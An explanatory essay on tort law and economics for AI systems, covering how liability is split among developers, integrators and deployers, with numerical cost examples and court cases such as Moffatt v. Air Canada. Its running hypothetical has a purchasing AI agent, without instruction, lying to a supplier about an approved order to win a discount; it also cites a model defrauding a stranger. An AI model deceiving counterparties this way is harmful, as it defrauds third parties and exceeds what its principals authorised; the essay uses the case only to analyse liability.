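# Agency, vicarious and product liability for AI developers and deployers, and their effect on safety incentives

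## Developers, deployers and the basic rules of tort liability

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury, even if the two never had a contract. Its goals are to compensate the injured and to give people and companies a reason to take care, because they may have to pay. Both goals depend on who is held liable. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, names the same two goals for liability when AI causes the harm.

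An AI system usually involves more than one company. The developer trains a model and supplies it to others. The deployer, a business or a private person, uses an AI system for a task. Often an integrator fine-tunes the developer's model or builds it into a product before it reaches the deployer. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as when a developer uses its own model to answer customer complaints.

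Many of the hard cases involve AI agents. A plain language model returns text on request. An AI agent, in Kolt's description, takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, under limited human supervision. The word "agent" has a much older meaning in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent is software, and scholars disagree about how much of agency law applies to it.

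### From training to daily use

Suppose a retail chain buys its stock through an AI agent that reads sales figures, asks suppliers for prices, negotiates by email and places orders. A software company, the integrator, built the agent on a model it rents from a developer.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers set these weights. They begin more or less at random. A learning algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After enough repetitions, the model predicts text well but can do little else. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples, and apply reinforcement learning, which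 adjusts the weights towards outputs that receive a high score. These later stages make the model follow instructions, write code or refuse to help with a weapon. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can determine it just by inspecting the weights, so a developer has to test the model to learn, for example, how often it makes false statements in a negotiation.

The integrator adapts the model to purchasing. It may fine-tune the model further on business correspondence. It writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that steer its behaviour, and the software that connects the model to an email account, a supplier database and an ordering system. Without those connections, the model could draft a misleading email but not send it.

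The retailer sets the agent's goal, such as keeping the shelves full and cutting the cost of goods by five per cent. It also chooses which accounts the agent may use, how much the agent may spend, and which messages and orders an employee must approve first. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the choice of goal, which stays with the human user, from the choice of means, which the agent makes. Better instructions can reduce the agent's discretion but not eliminate it because, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, foreseeing every situation and writing it into the task would be prohibitively expensive.

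The table shows what each company can change. Its last column draws on Reed and colleagues' account of who knows what along the supply chain.

| Party | What it can change | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, refusals, testing before release, monitoring of its own service, updates, customers' access | The model's limits and known failures, but not how each customer will use it |
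| Integrator | Further fine-tuning, system prompt, tools, default permissions, approval steps, logs | The intended use; often less technical skill than the developer |
| Deployer | The task, instructions, permissions, spending limits, human review, and whether to use an agent at all | Its own business and what a failure would cost, but often not the faults that companies upstream have found |

The supplier who receives the agent's emails is not in the table because it had no part in producing them. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) draws a similar contrast between a driver who chooses an autonomous car, and so has at least some say over the risk, and a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment.

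Those who receive a product often don't learn about its risks. Reed and colleagues give several reasons: companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; they may not realise they have created a risk; and some faults appear only when components from different companies are combined. For example, a model that negotiates honestly in the developer's tests might behave differently under a deployer's system prompt that rewards every discount.

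Either the developer or the integrator might add a confirmation step before the agent commits money, and either might hold the logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that whichever company controls the recording equipment should have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals. It also warns that a single permissions prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting over time. Some controls work better at one level than another. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), changing the model itself prevents leaks of sensitive training data more reliably than adding separate safeguards to every product built on it. It also describes how the EU's AI Act divides the chain into model providers, system providers and deployers, which roughly correspond to the developer, integrator and deployer here.

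### Hosted models and downloaded weights

How much control a developer keeps after release depends on how it releases the model. Most leading models run on computers that the developer controls or rents. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but they never handle the weights. According to Ramakrishnan, this arrangement lets the developer watch for suspicious patterns of use, require proof of age or profession, correct the model when new faults are found, and suspend a customer. The developer keeps these powers even over versions that customers have fine-tuned through the API. Ramakrishnan calls these protections imperfect but substantial.

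A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, it cannot see what users do with their copies, or correct or recall them. A person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Publication also has benefits, including for safety, because outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings in ways an API does not allow. Structured access lies between the two, and under it a developer might give trusted researchers the weights and the public only an API.

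If the integrator rents a hosted model for the purchasing agent, the developer might notice that thousands of the agent's emails contain false claims. If the integrator instead runs downloaded weights on its own servers, only the integrator or the retailer can notice, and an improved version from the developer helps only if someone installs it.

### Duty, breach, causation and damages

The most general tort is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damages.

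Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes put the customer in hospital. *Duty* means that the law required the shop to take care towards this customer. Duty is usually easy to show for physical injury, because anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of bodily harm owes a general duty of reasonable care. It is much harder to show for financial loss alone, because American courts generally require a contract or some other special relationship between the parties. *Breach* means that the shop fell short of reasonable care, perhaps because it never tested the chatbot on obvious safety questions.

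*Causation* links the breach to the injury. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and whether it was a foreseeable sort of harm. If proper testing would not have revealed the bad answer, the shop's failure to test did not cause the injury. When several companies are involved, the "but for" question can be very hard to answer. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that English courts may ask instead whether a party materially contributed to the damage. *Damages* are the money the court awards for the customer's loss, such as medical bills and missed wages. A customer who read the answer but ignored it has no claim, because they lost nothing.

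### Fault-based, strict and vicarious liability

Negligence is a form of fault-based liability. A driver who looks at her phone and hits a cyclist must pay because she drove carelessly. If she had driven with proper care and hit him anyway, she would owe nothing.

Under strict liability, taking care is not a defence, so a demolition company whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if it followed every precaution. Some rules of product liability, which covers makers and sellers of defective products, are strict, while others are closer to negligence.

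Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's tort because of the relationship between them. A courier firm pays when its driver carelessly damages a parked car on his round, even if the firm hired him sensibly and trained him well. The driver must still have committed a tort. For employers, the rule is called *respondeat superior*. A firm that hired a driver with a string of convictions could also be liable for its own carelessness in hiring. Because claims for negligent selection and supervision rest on the firm's own fault, Gabison and Xian separate them from vicarious liability.

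### AI systems have no legal personality

An AI system is not a legal person, so it owns nothing, owes no duties and cannot be sued or ordered to pay damages. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, starts from this premise in its legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. As the law firm Freshfields summarises the reasoning, AI systems cannot be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility to others. The same premise complicates vicarious liability, because if software cannot commit a tort, there is no tort for which someone else could be vicariously liable. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that nobody is vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system as such.

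Under every theory of AI liability, therefore, the liable party has to be a person or company. A defendant may still try to argue that the system acted on its own and that no human is to blame, but Ramakrishnan notes that California's Assembly Bill 316 prohibits defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. Even without that defence, it can still be unclear who is liable. The companies that design, deploy and use an AI agent may each bear part of the responsibility, and each can blame the others, which Kolt calls the "many hands" problem.

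### A purchasing agent that defrauds a supplier

Now suppose the retailer's agent needs 500 lamps. To get a discount, it emails the supplier that the retailer has approved a further order of 20,000 lamps for next month. Nobody at the retailer approved such an order or told the agent to say so. The supplier grants the discount and spends $180,000 on materials for the larger order, which never arrives. If a human buyer had written the email knowing it was false, this would be ordinary fraud.

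Each company could have taken precautions. The developer could have tested the model for deception in negotiations and trained it not to deceive. The integrator could have blocked any message about an order that did not appear in the ordering system. The retailer could have had an employee read messages about future purchases, or set a goal that put less pressure on price. Economists call the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and the facts so far don't show which company that is.

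The supplier might begin with deceit, the tort that covers fraud. Deceit requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and no person at any of the three companies knew of the email. The supplier could ask the court to treat the email as the retailer's own statement. That may succeed in England. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports that liability may arise for a chatbot's negligent or even fraudulent misstatement if it is made on behalf of a legal person or that person adopts it. This claim would be against the retailer, even if the developer's training caused the false statement.

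The developer could in principle be liable for negligence. On Ramakrishnan's reading of current American law, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, since no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. But the supplier lost only money. Ramakrishnan considers a nearly identical case, in which a model defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable, and finds that the developer owes the victim no duty under existing doctrine, however carelessly it built the model. He compares this to *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York decision in which a company had lent money in reliance on an audit report that the borrower's accountants had prepared negligently. The lender could not recover from the accountants because it had no special relationship with them.

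Vicarious liability would require an employee or legal agent, or a court willing to treat software as one. Product liability would require a defective product, and American courts seldom use it to compensate for purely financial losses. The contracts between the retailer, integrator and developer may shift the cost among them, but the supplier is not a party to those contracts.

Small changes in the facts would change the answers. If the agent had bought the wrong lamp oil and a customer had suffered burns, the loss would be physical and the developer's duty much easier to establish. If the integrator had been running downloaded weights, the developer could not have seen the emails, and the supplier could hardly complain that the developer failed to monitor them. The taskforce's statement, which does not bind any court, also leaves open how liability would be divided. In a passage that Pinsent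 Masons quotes, the taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer "and/or" deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That wording is consistent with the retailer paying the whole $180,000, the developer paying it, or any split between them.

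## Which party can prevent the harm at least cost

In the lamp case, the developer, the integrator and the retailer could each have taken a precaution. To choose among such parties, economists who study tort law add the harm from accidents to the money and effort spent on preventing them, and prefer the liability rule that makes the sum smallest. A rule that eliminated every accident would fail this test if the precautions cost more than the accidents.

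### The least-cost avoider and the Hand formula

Guido Calabresi developed this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at least cost. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to owe. The court therefore only has to identify the party, which can work out for itself which precautions are worth taking.

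Gabison and Xian think that this reasoning points to the provider of an AI agent, because users are badly placed to find defects in an agent and might be unable to change how it works if they found one. This is convincing for faults in the weights, but less so for harm from a deployer's own choices, such as letting an agent send emails unsupervised. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that AI moves control from users to producers, but that some liability should stay with the operator, who still decides when to use a system and can watch it at work.

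A court can use a related test to decide whether a party was careless. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when B < P × L.

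P × L is the expected loss, so a 2% chance of a $1 million loss is an expected loss of $20,000. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between B and the *reduction* in expected loss. For precautions that come in degrees, Buiten and colleagues put the efficient level at the point where one more dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

### One model, 1,000 deployers

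Suppose that 1,000 deployers use the same model, and each faces a 2% chance a year that its AI system will do $1 million of harm to a stranger. On average, 20 people a year suffer a total of $20 million of harm. The developer can make a fix that halves the risk for every deployer. Each deployer can also halve its own risk by paying an employee to review the system's outputs. Both precautions together cut the risk to a quarter.

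In Case A, the fix costs $5 million a year and review costs each deployer $6,000, or $6 million for all of them.

| Precautions in Case A | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| Fix only | $5m | $10m | $15m |
| Review only | $6m | $10m | $16m |
| Both | $11m | $5m | $16m |

The fix alone is the cheapest outcome, so the developer is the least-cost avoider. Under the Hand formula, a deployer that skips review is careless if the developer has not made the fix, because review costs the deployer $6,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. Once the developer has made the fix, review prevents only $5,000 of expected harm, so skipping it is reasonable. A deployer therefore can't work out its duty of care without knowing what the developer has done.

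The first case assumes no bargaining between the companies. If only the developer is liable, it spends $5 million on the fix to save $10 million in damages. The deployers owe nothing, so they don't review, and the total cost is $15 million, the lowest possible. If only the deployers are liable, the developer has no reason to make the fix. Each deployer spends $6,000 on review to save $10,000 in damages. This rule also leads companies to take care, but they use the more expensive precaution, so the total cost is $16 million.

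Bargaining can correct this. Under deployer-only liability, each deployer bears $16,000 a year, of which $6,000 is for review and $10,000 is expected damages. The developer could offer a fixed version of the model for an extra $5,500. A deployer that accepted could stop reviewing and would bear $15,500. If every deployer accepted, the developer would collect $5.5 million for a fix that cost $5 million, and the total cost would fall to $15 million. Developer-only liability needs no such correction, because paying the deployers to review as well would cost the developer $6 million and save it only $5 million.

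### When it does not matter who is liable

The example follows the economist Ronald Coase's general argument that if people can negotiate and enforce agreements at no cost, they will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them the law makes liable. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) applies this argument to principals and agents, using both terms broadly enough to include a company and its independent contractors.

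Sykes concludes that whether the law holds only the agent liable or the firm as well is unlikely to matter much if the agent can pay every judgment in full and shifting liability by contract costs little. Under those conditions, the parties can divide the liability the same way under either rule. For example, if a courier firm is liable along with its driver for damage he causes, they can agree that he will reimburse the firm, and if only the driver is liable, they can agree that the firm will cover him. When either condition fails, the rule can change how much care people take.

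Shifting liability often costs more than it is worth. If a harm is small or unlikely, the parties may not bother to negotiate over it, and a right to reimbursement is worth little if enforcing it means a second lawsuit. In Case A, replacing review with the fix saves each deployer at most $6,000 a year, before any payment to the developer. That amount would not cover many hours of a lawyer's time. No single deployer would pay $5 million for the fix, so the bargain works only if the developer offers the fixed model to everyone at a standard price.

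The deployers must also be able to tell whether they are getting the safety they paid for. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the careless ones lose business. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen more thoroughly can't charge more for its meals, and all the restaurants take too little care. A deployer deciding whether to pay $5,500 for a safer model may be as poorly informed as the diners who know only the average. It can learn almost nothing from its own record, because its chance of a year without harm is 98% before the fix and 99% after it.

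Even a buyer who understands the risk may not be able to contract for care. Arlen and MacLeod (2003), in *Malpractice Liability for Physicians and Managed Care Organizations*, studied American health plans that oversee the treatment doctors give. They found that doctors and plans take too little care without liability for negligence, even when patients foresee the danger. Much of the necessary care happens after the parties sign the contract, and the contract cannot specify it. The same is true of some of a developer's care, such as investigating strange outputs or deciding how quickly to correct a newly found fault.

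### Defendants with too little to lose

Sykes's other condition is that the wrongdoer can pay. A party that cannot pay the damages a court may award is judgment-proof. Because it can lose only what it has, it treats a large harm as a smaller one and spends too little on prevention.

In Case A with developer-only liability, the result changes if the developer has only $12 million that a court could take, whether or not it has paid for the fix. Without the fix, it causes $20 million of harm and pays $12 million, leaving the victims to bear $8 million. With the fix, it causes $10 million of harm and pays all of it. The fix saves the developer only $2 million in damages, although it reduces the harm by $10 million. Because the fix costs $5 million, the developer skips it. The deployers don't review either, because they are not liable, so the total cost returns to $20 million. The developer would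 gain from the fix only if it had more than $15 million to lose.

Deployers can be judgment-proof too. Under deployer-only liability, review costs a deployer $6,000 and cuts its chance of a judgment by one percentage point, so review is worth buying only for a deployer with more than $600,000 to lose. A deployer with $1 million to lose saves an expected $10,000 and will pay for review, but one with $500,000 saves only $5,000 and will not.

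Assuming that harms arrive at their average rate may overstate the developer's ability to pay for them. All 1,000 deployers use the same model, so one fault may affect them all at once. Buiten and colleagues expect many AI risks to be of this kind, with rare failures that each affect many people. Suppose that instead of 20 separate harms, there is a 2% chance each year that one fault harms a stranger at every deployer, for $1 billion in all. Expected harm is still $20 million, and the fix still halves it. But the developer now saves only 1% of whatever it has to lose, so a $5 million fix is worthwhile only if the developer has more than $500 million at stake. The dividing line for each deployer is still $600,000, because no deployer ever owes more than $1 million. Together, the deployers may therefore be able to pay damages that would bankrupt the developer.

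Sykes describes two further effects of insolvency. The companies involved gain from it jointly, so they may deliberately avoid buying insurance. Their prices are also too low, and they sell too much. Both effects appear in the example. A wealthy developer would make the fix and owe $10 million in damages, so it would have to charge its 1,000 customers an average of $15,000 each to cover both. The developer with $12 million would skip the fix, lose everything it had, and need to charge only $12,000, making the less safe model $3,000 cheaper.

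One response is vicarious liability, which would make the deployers pay whatever damages the developer can't. Without the fix, they would owe $8 million. They could instead pay the developer $4 million to make the fix, and that would be all they bear. The developer would then bear $11 million ($5 million for the fix and $10 million in damages, less the payment) rather than $12 million. The total would again be $15 million. Vicarious liability gives the deployers a reason to make the developer careful, even though it doesn't make them any better at training models.

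### Care that the other company cannot see

That solution depends on whether the deployers can check the developer's work. In Sykes's analysis, vicarious liability works well when a principal can easily observe an agent's precautions, because the principal can order them and refuse to pay an agent who disobeys. If the principal can see only whether an accident happened, it has to base rewards and penalties on the outcome. A penalty has no effect on an agent that would already lose everything after an accident. The principal can still offer a bonus for a year without accidents, but it may be unwilling to pay a large enough one.

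Vicarious liability could even reduce care when the agent can't pay for the harm. It makes the agent less valuable to the principal, which may then pay the agent less, and an agent who earns less has less to lose. Sykes thinks this effect is usually small, and he describes others that work in the other direction. Principals may switch to agents who can pay, or punish a small accident more heavily than a court could. The business also no longer grows larger than is worthwhile, because it has to cover the harm it causes. On balance, he expects the rule will rarely, if ever, reduce welfare by weakening the incentives of agents who can't pay. He is more worried about agents who can pay but whose principals find it too expensive to recover the money from them, because these agents would have taken care if they had been personally liable.

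Kolt warns that monitoring and incentives may work poorly on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret and act at a speed and scale that people can't match. But for liability between companies, the deployer may not need to follow every decision an agent makes. It needs to know whether the developer ran a certain test or made a certain fix, which an independent audit could establish. The developer also has trouble monitoring the deployer. Even when it hosts the model, it can see the outputs but not whether an employee at the deployer read them before acting on them.

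### Avoiding liability by outsourcing

American law usually makes a business vicariously liable for its employees but not for its independent contractors, and the distinction depends largely on how much control the business has over the worker. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that this rule discourages businesses from supervising workers closely, even when supervision would be the cheapest way to prevent harm, because it may make them liable for the workers' torts. The rule also encourages businesses to give dangerous work to contractors who can't pay damages.

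If courts applied the same distinction to AI suppliers, a deployer that inspected its supplier's tests and insisted on changes might be liable for the supplier's mistakes, while a deployer that asked no questions might not be. The second deployer could also save $3,000 a year by choosing the developer with $12 million over the wealthy one, without paying for any of the extra harm.

Arlen and MacLeod also suggest, in *Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, that control should lead to liability whatever the contract calls the relationship. They model health plans that review doctors' decisions and so change how much care the doctors take. They conclude that holding the plan liable is efficient, although the law generally treats the doctors as independent contractors. An integrator that decides which actions a deployer's staff may approve affects how much care the staff take in much the same way.

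Scholars disagree about how often businesses escape liability this way. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls the usual account of *respondeat superior*'s decline incomplete and argues that the doctrine still has force in an economy full of subsidiaries and contractors. His examples include banks that use outside call centres, and technology platforms that connect consumers to app developers. If he is right, outsourcing protects a business less than Arlen and MacLeod's argument suggests, but their point about incentives still holds wherever the law does not make businesses liable for their contractors.

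### When both should take care

In Case A, one precaution was enough. In Case B, the fix costs $4 million and review costs $2,000 per deployer, or $2 million in all. The total cost, including harm, is $20 million with neither precaution, $14 million with the fix, $12 million with review and $11 million with both. Both parties should therefore act, and making only one of them liable no longer gives the best result unless they bargain.

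| Who is liable | Bargaining | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | None | Fix, $15m | Fix, $14m |
| Developer only | Cheap and enforceable | Fix, $15m | Both, $11m |
| Deployers only | None | Review, $16m | Review, $12m |
| Deployers only | Cheap and enforceable | Fix, $15m | Both, $11m |

If the parties can bargain, a liable developer in Case B would pay each deployer a little over $2,000 to review, perhaps as a discount, because each review saves the developer $5,000 in damages. The developer would need proof that the reviews took place, since a deployer that owes no damages would gain by taking the discount and skipping the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that a rule exempts from liability is likely to invest too little in reducing it. Its example is a human supervisor who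 is liable for approving an AI system's last step, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

In Case B, no split of the damages will lead the developer to make the fix and the deployers to review without bargaining. Once the deployers are reviewing, the fix prevents another $5 million of harm and costs $4 million, so the developer will make it only if it pays at least 80% of the damages. Once the developer has made the fix, review prevents $5,000 of harm per deployer and costs $2,000, so a deployer will review only if it pays at least 40%. These minimum shares add up to 120%. Under an equal split, the deployers review and the developer does nothing, for a total of $12 million.

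Buiten and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. At one extreme, care is a *substitute* when either party's effort is enough, and the law should hold liable the party that can take care at lower cost. If the law picks the wrong party, the two may bargain to shift the liability to the right one. At the other extreme, care is a *complement* when one party's effort achieves nothing without the other's, as with the sensors and the software of a self-driving car. Each party may then do nothing because it expects the other to do nothing. If the parties can vary how much they spend, splitting liability equally makes each spend too little, because a party that pays half of the damages spends another dollar only if that prevents at least two dollars of harm.

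Bargaining doesn't solve the problem of complements if neither party can prove its effort, because any contract that shifts part of one party's liability to the other also weakens the first party's reason to take care. Buiten and colleagues therefore argue that the two parties' payments may have to add up to more than the efficient level of harm would justify, and sometimes to more than the actual harm. In one of their examples, the total is less than the actual harm. An accident that costs €1 million has a 5% probability if either party is careless and a 3% probability if both are careful. Carelessness accounts for two-fifths of the risk, so a court could charge each party €400,000 after an accident. Each then faces the full cost of its own carelessness, and the victim receives €800,000. The court would need to know both probabilities, which it rarely does.

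The precautions in Cases A and B lie between these extremes. Each works alone but adds less once the other is in place.

Negligence can also make both parties act. Suppose that in Case B courts treat the fix as due care for the developer and review as due care for the deployers. A developer that skipped the fix would save $4 million but owe at least the $5 million of harm the fix would have prevented. A deployer that skipped review would save $2,000 but owe at least $5,000. Both therefore take care without having to bargain, for a total cost of $11 million. But the victims bear the remaining $5 million of harm, and courts have to know which precautions were worth taking. Buiten and colleagues point out that courts would not need to know this under strict liability, because the liable party itself weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

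### How much to use the system

The amount of harm depends on how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell separates the *level of care*, such as how attentively someone drives, from the *level of activity*, such as how many miles they drive. He measures social welfare as

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

where x is the level of care, y is the level of activity, a is what the activity is worth to the injurer after the cost of care, and l is the expected harm per unit of activity. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm. Its own gain is then also a(x, y) − y × l(x), so it chooses the levels of both care and activity that are best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing for the remaining harm. It chooses y as if the second term were zero, and does too much.

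The same thing happens with a product. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who take due care owe nothing under a negligence rule when they hit a pedestrian. Competition keeps fares low, so people take too many taxis and there are too many accidents. Strict liability would raise fares by the amount of the expected harm.

Even after the fix in Case A, each deployer's system causes $10,000 of expected harm a year. Under negligence, a deployer that gains only $7,000 a year from the system would keep using it, and strangers would lose more than the deployer gained. If the developer were strictly liable, it would raise its price by about $10,000 and the deployer would stop. But a developer that can't tell risky customers from safe ones has to charge them all the same price, so the safe customers subsidise the risky ones. Strict liability for the deployers avoids this because each pays for the harm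 from its own use.

When victims can also reduce the risk, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear all the accident losses to drive or walk the right amount, and they can't both do so. Negligence leads to too much driving, and strict liability with a defence against careless victims leads to too much walking. The better rule depends on whose activity matters more. For the customer who mixed two cleaning products on a chatbot's advice, both the shop's use of the chatbot and the customer's reliance on it may matter. For a stranger defrauded by a deployer's AI agent, the deployer's activity probably matters more.

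Reducing the use of AI is not always good. Buiten and colleagues expect AI to be generally safer than the alternatives, so a rule that discourages its use may send people back to something more dangerous. For example, if an AI system causes $10,000 of harm a year but the employee it replaces would have caused $15,000, full liability for the AI system's harm and none for the employee's would encourage businesses to keep the employee, who causes more harm. The developer also may not be able to charge for every benefit that its model brings to others. Herbosch counts such benefits to outsiders among the few features of AI that call for changes to existing law.

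### Formal models of AI supply chains

The numerical example takes the costs of precautions as given and places no limits on how companies bargain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models the market in more detail. One provider supplies an AI model to at least two competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides on its own safety investment, and chooses how much to produce.

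Investment in the model means safety training on additional data. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β, with N = k + (n + 1)^ρ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much imperfect training adds to costs, β measures how quickly more data helps, k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ reflects an assumption that the firm's data is more relevant to its work. Because the two kinds of data add up to one total, the provider's effort can always replace some of the firm's. The model therefore does not cover a fault that only one of them can prevent.

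Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. This can happen when the developer pays for a fix before negotiating with the deployers. In Case A with deployer-only liability, the fix costs the developer $5 million and saves the deployers $6 million in review costs. If the developer makes the fix first and the two sides then divide the saving equally, it receives only $3 million. Foreseeing this, it leaves the model as it is. The earlier bargain worked because the deployers agreed to the price before the developer spent the money.

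In the main version of the model, only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. Tsoy also considers a provider that is liable for accidents and finds the case similar. Sykes's argument implies this result for companies that can pay damages and adjust their fees. But the model covers errors of limited impact and excludes catastrophic risks, where the developer is least likely to be able to pay and the choice of defendant matters most.

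*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies minimum safety standards rather than liability. In its model, one company builds a general AI system, a specialist adapts it, and they share the revenue. Each must meet the minimum the regulator sets for it. A weak standard can reduce safety investment because each company's choice depends on what it expects from the other. Tsoy does not find this effect in a model with competing firms and explicit negotiation over fees, so the effect may depend on the first model's simpler assumptions. Courts could conceivably produce a similar effect by setting a low standard of care for one company, but neither model covers that case.

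Downstream liability can also change what an upstream company builds. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a firm that can design a medical AI system to be equally accurate for two types of patients or more accurate for one of them. The firm's choice depends on the level of liability. In the paper's numerical cases, welfare is highest just below or just above the level at which the firm switches designs. A small increase in liability near that level can therefore help or hurt patients, depending on which design it leads the firm to sell.

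## Holding a business to what its AI system says and does

The most direct way to hold a deployer liable is attribution, which treats what its AI system says or does as the deployer's own statement or act. If a shop's website shows the wrong price, for example, the shop has stated that price. Unlike vicarious liability, attribution does not require a court to find that someone or something other than the deployer did wrong, so it works even though an AI system, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes, has no legal duties to breach.

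A court that attributes a chatbot's false answer to the company must still decide whether the company is liable only if it was careless or dishonest. Solicitors Journal treats this question as separate from attribution, with possible standards ranging from strict liability to intentional wrongdoing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page of the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within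 a week, but did not get it. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a much-repeated phrase that was not the airline's own wording. He called the argument remarkable and held that Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website. The argument would probably have failed for a human employee too, because employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

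Rivers then applied the ordinary tort of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, even though the loss was purely financial, because it was selling Moffatt a service. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since customers had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

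The finding of carelessness is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers discussed no evidence of how anyone had built or tested it. He relied on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to double-check the chatbot's answers. This reasoning comes close to treating a wrong answer as proof of carelessness. The decision mentions no supplier of the chatbot, so it gives no guidance on how to divide a loss between deployer and developer.

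Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The law professor Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling carries little weight as a precedent, but its point about attribution is hard to fault.

### Google's AI Overviews

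In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court I went further. On 28 May, it barred Google from repeating false claims about two related publishing companies. The claims appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes in response to searches. When users typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then stated that there were signs of fraud and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and one source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publishers.

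Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had held that a search engine has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation, because it can't vet the whole web and people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The Munich court refused to apply this rule to AI Overviews. The summary had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and people can search the web without a summary. The court also worried that the publishers would be left unprotected, since they could not sue the websites, which had never made the false statements.

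Google's lawyers added that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would be much less useful. It did not ask whether Google had been careless, because the publishers wanted an order to stop, which requires no fault under German law. A claim for damages generally requires fault, so the ruling does not establish that Google would have to compensate the publishers. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000.

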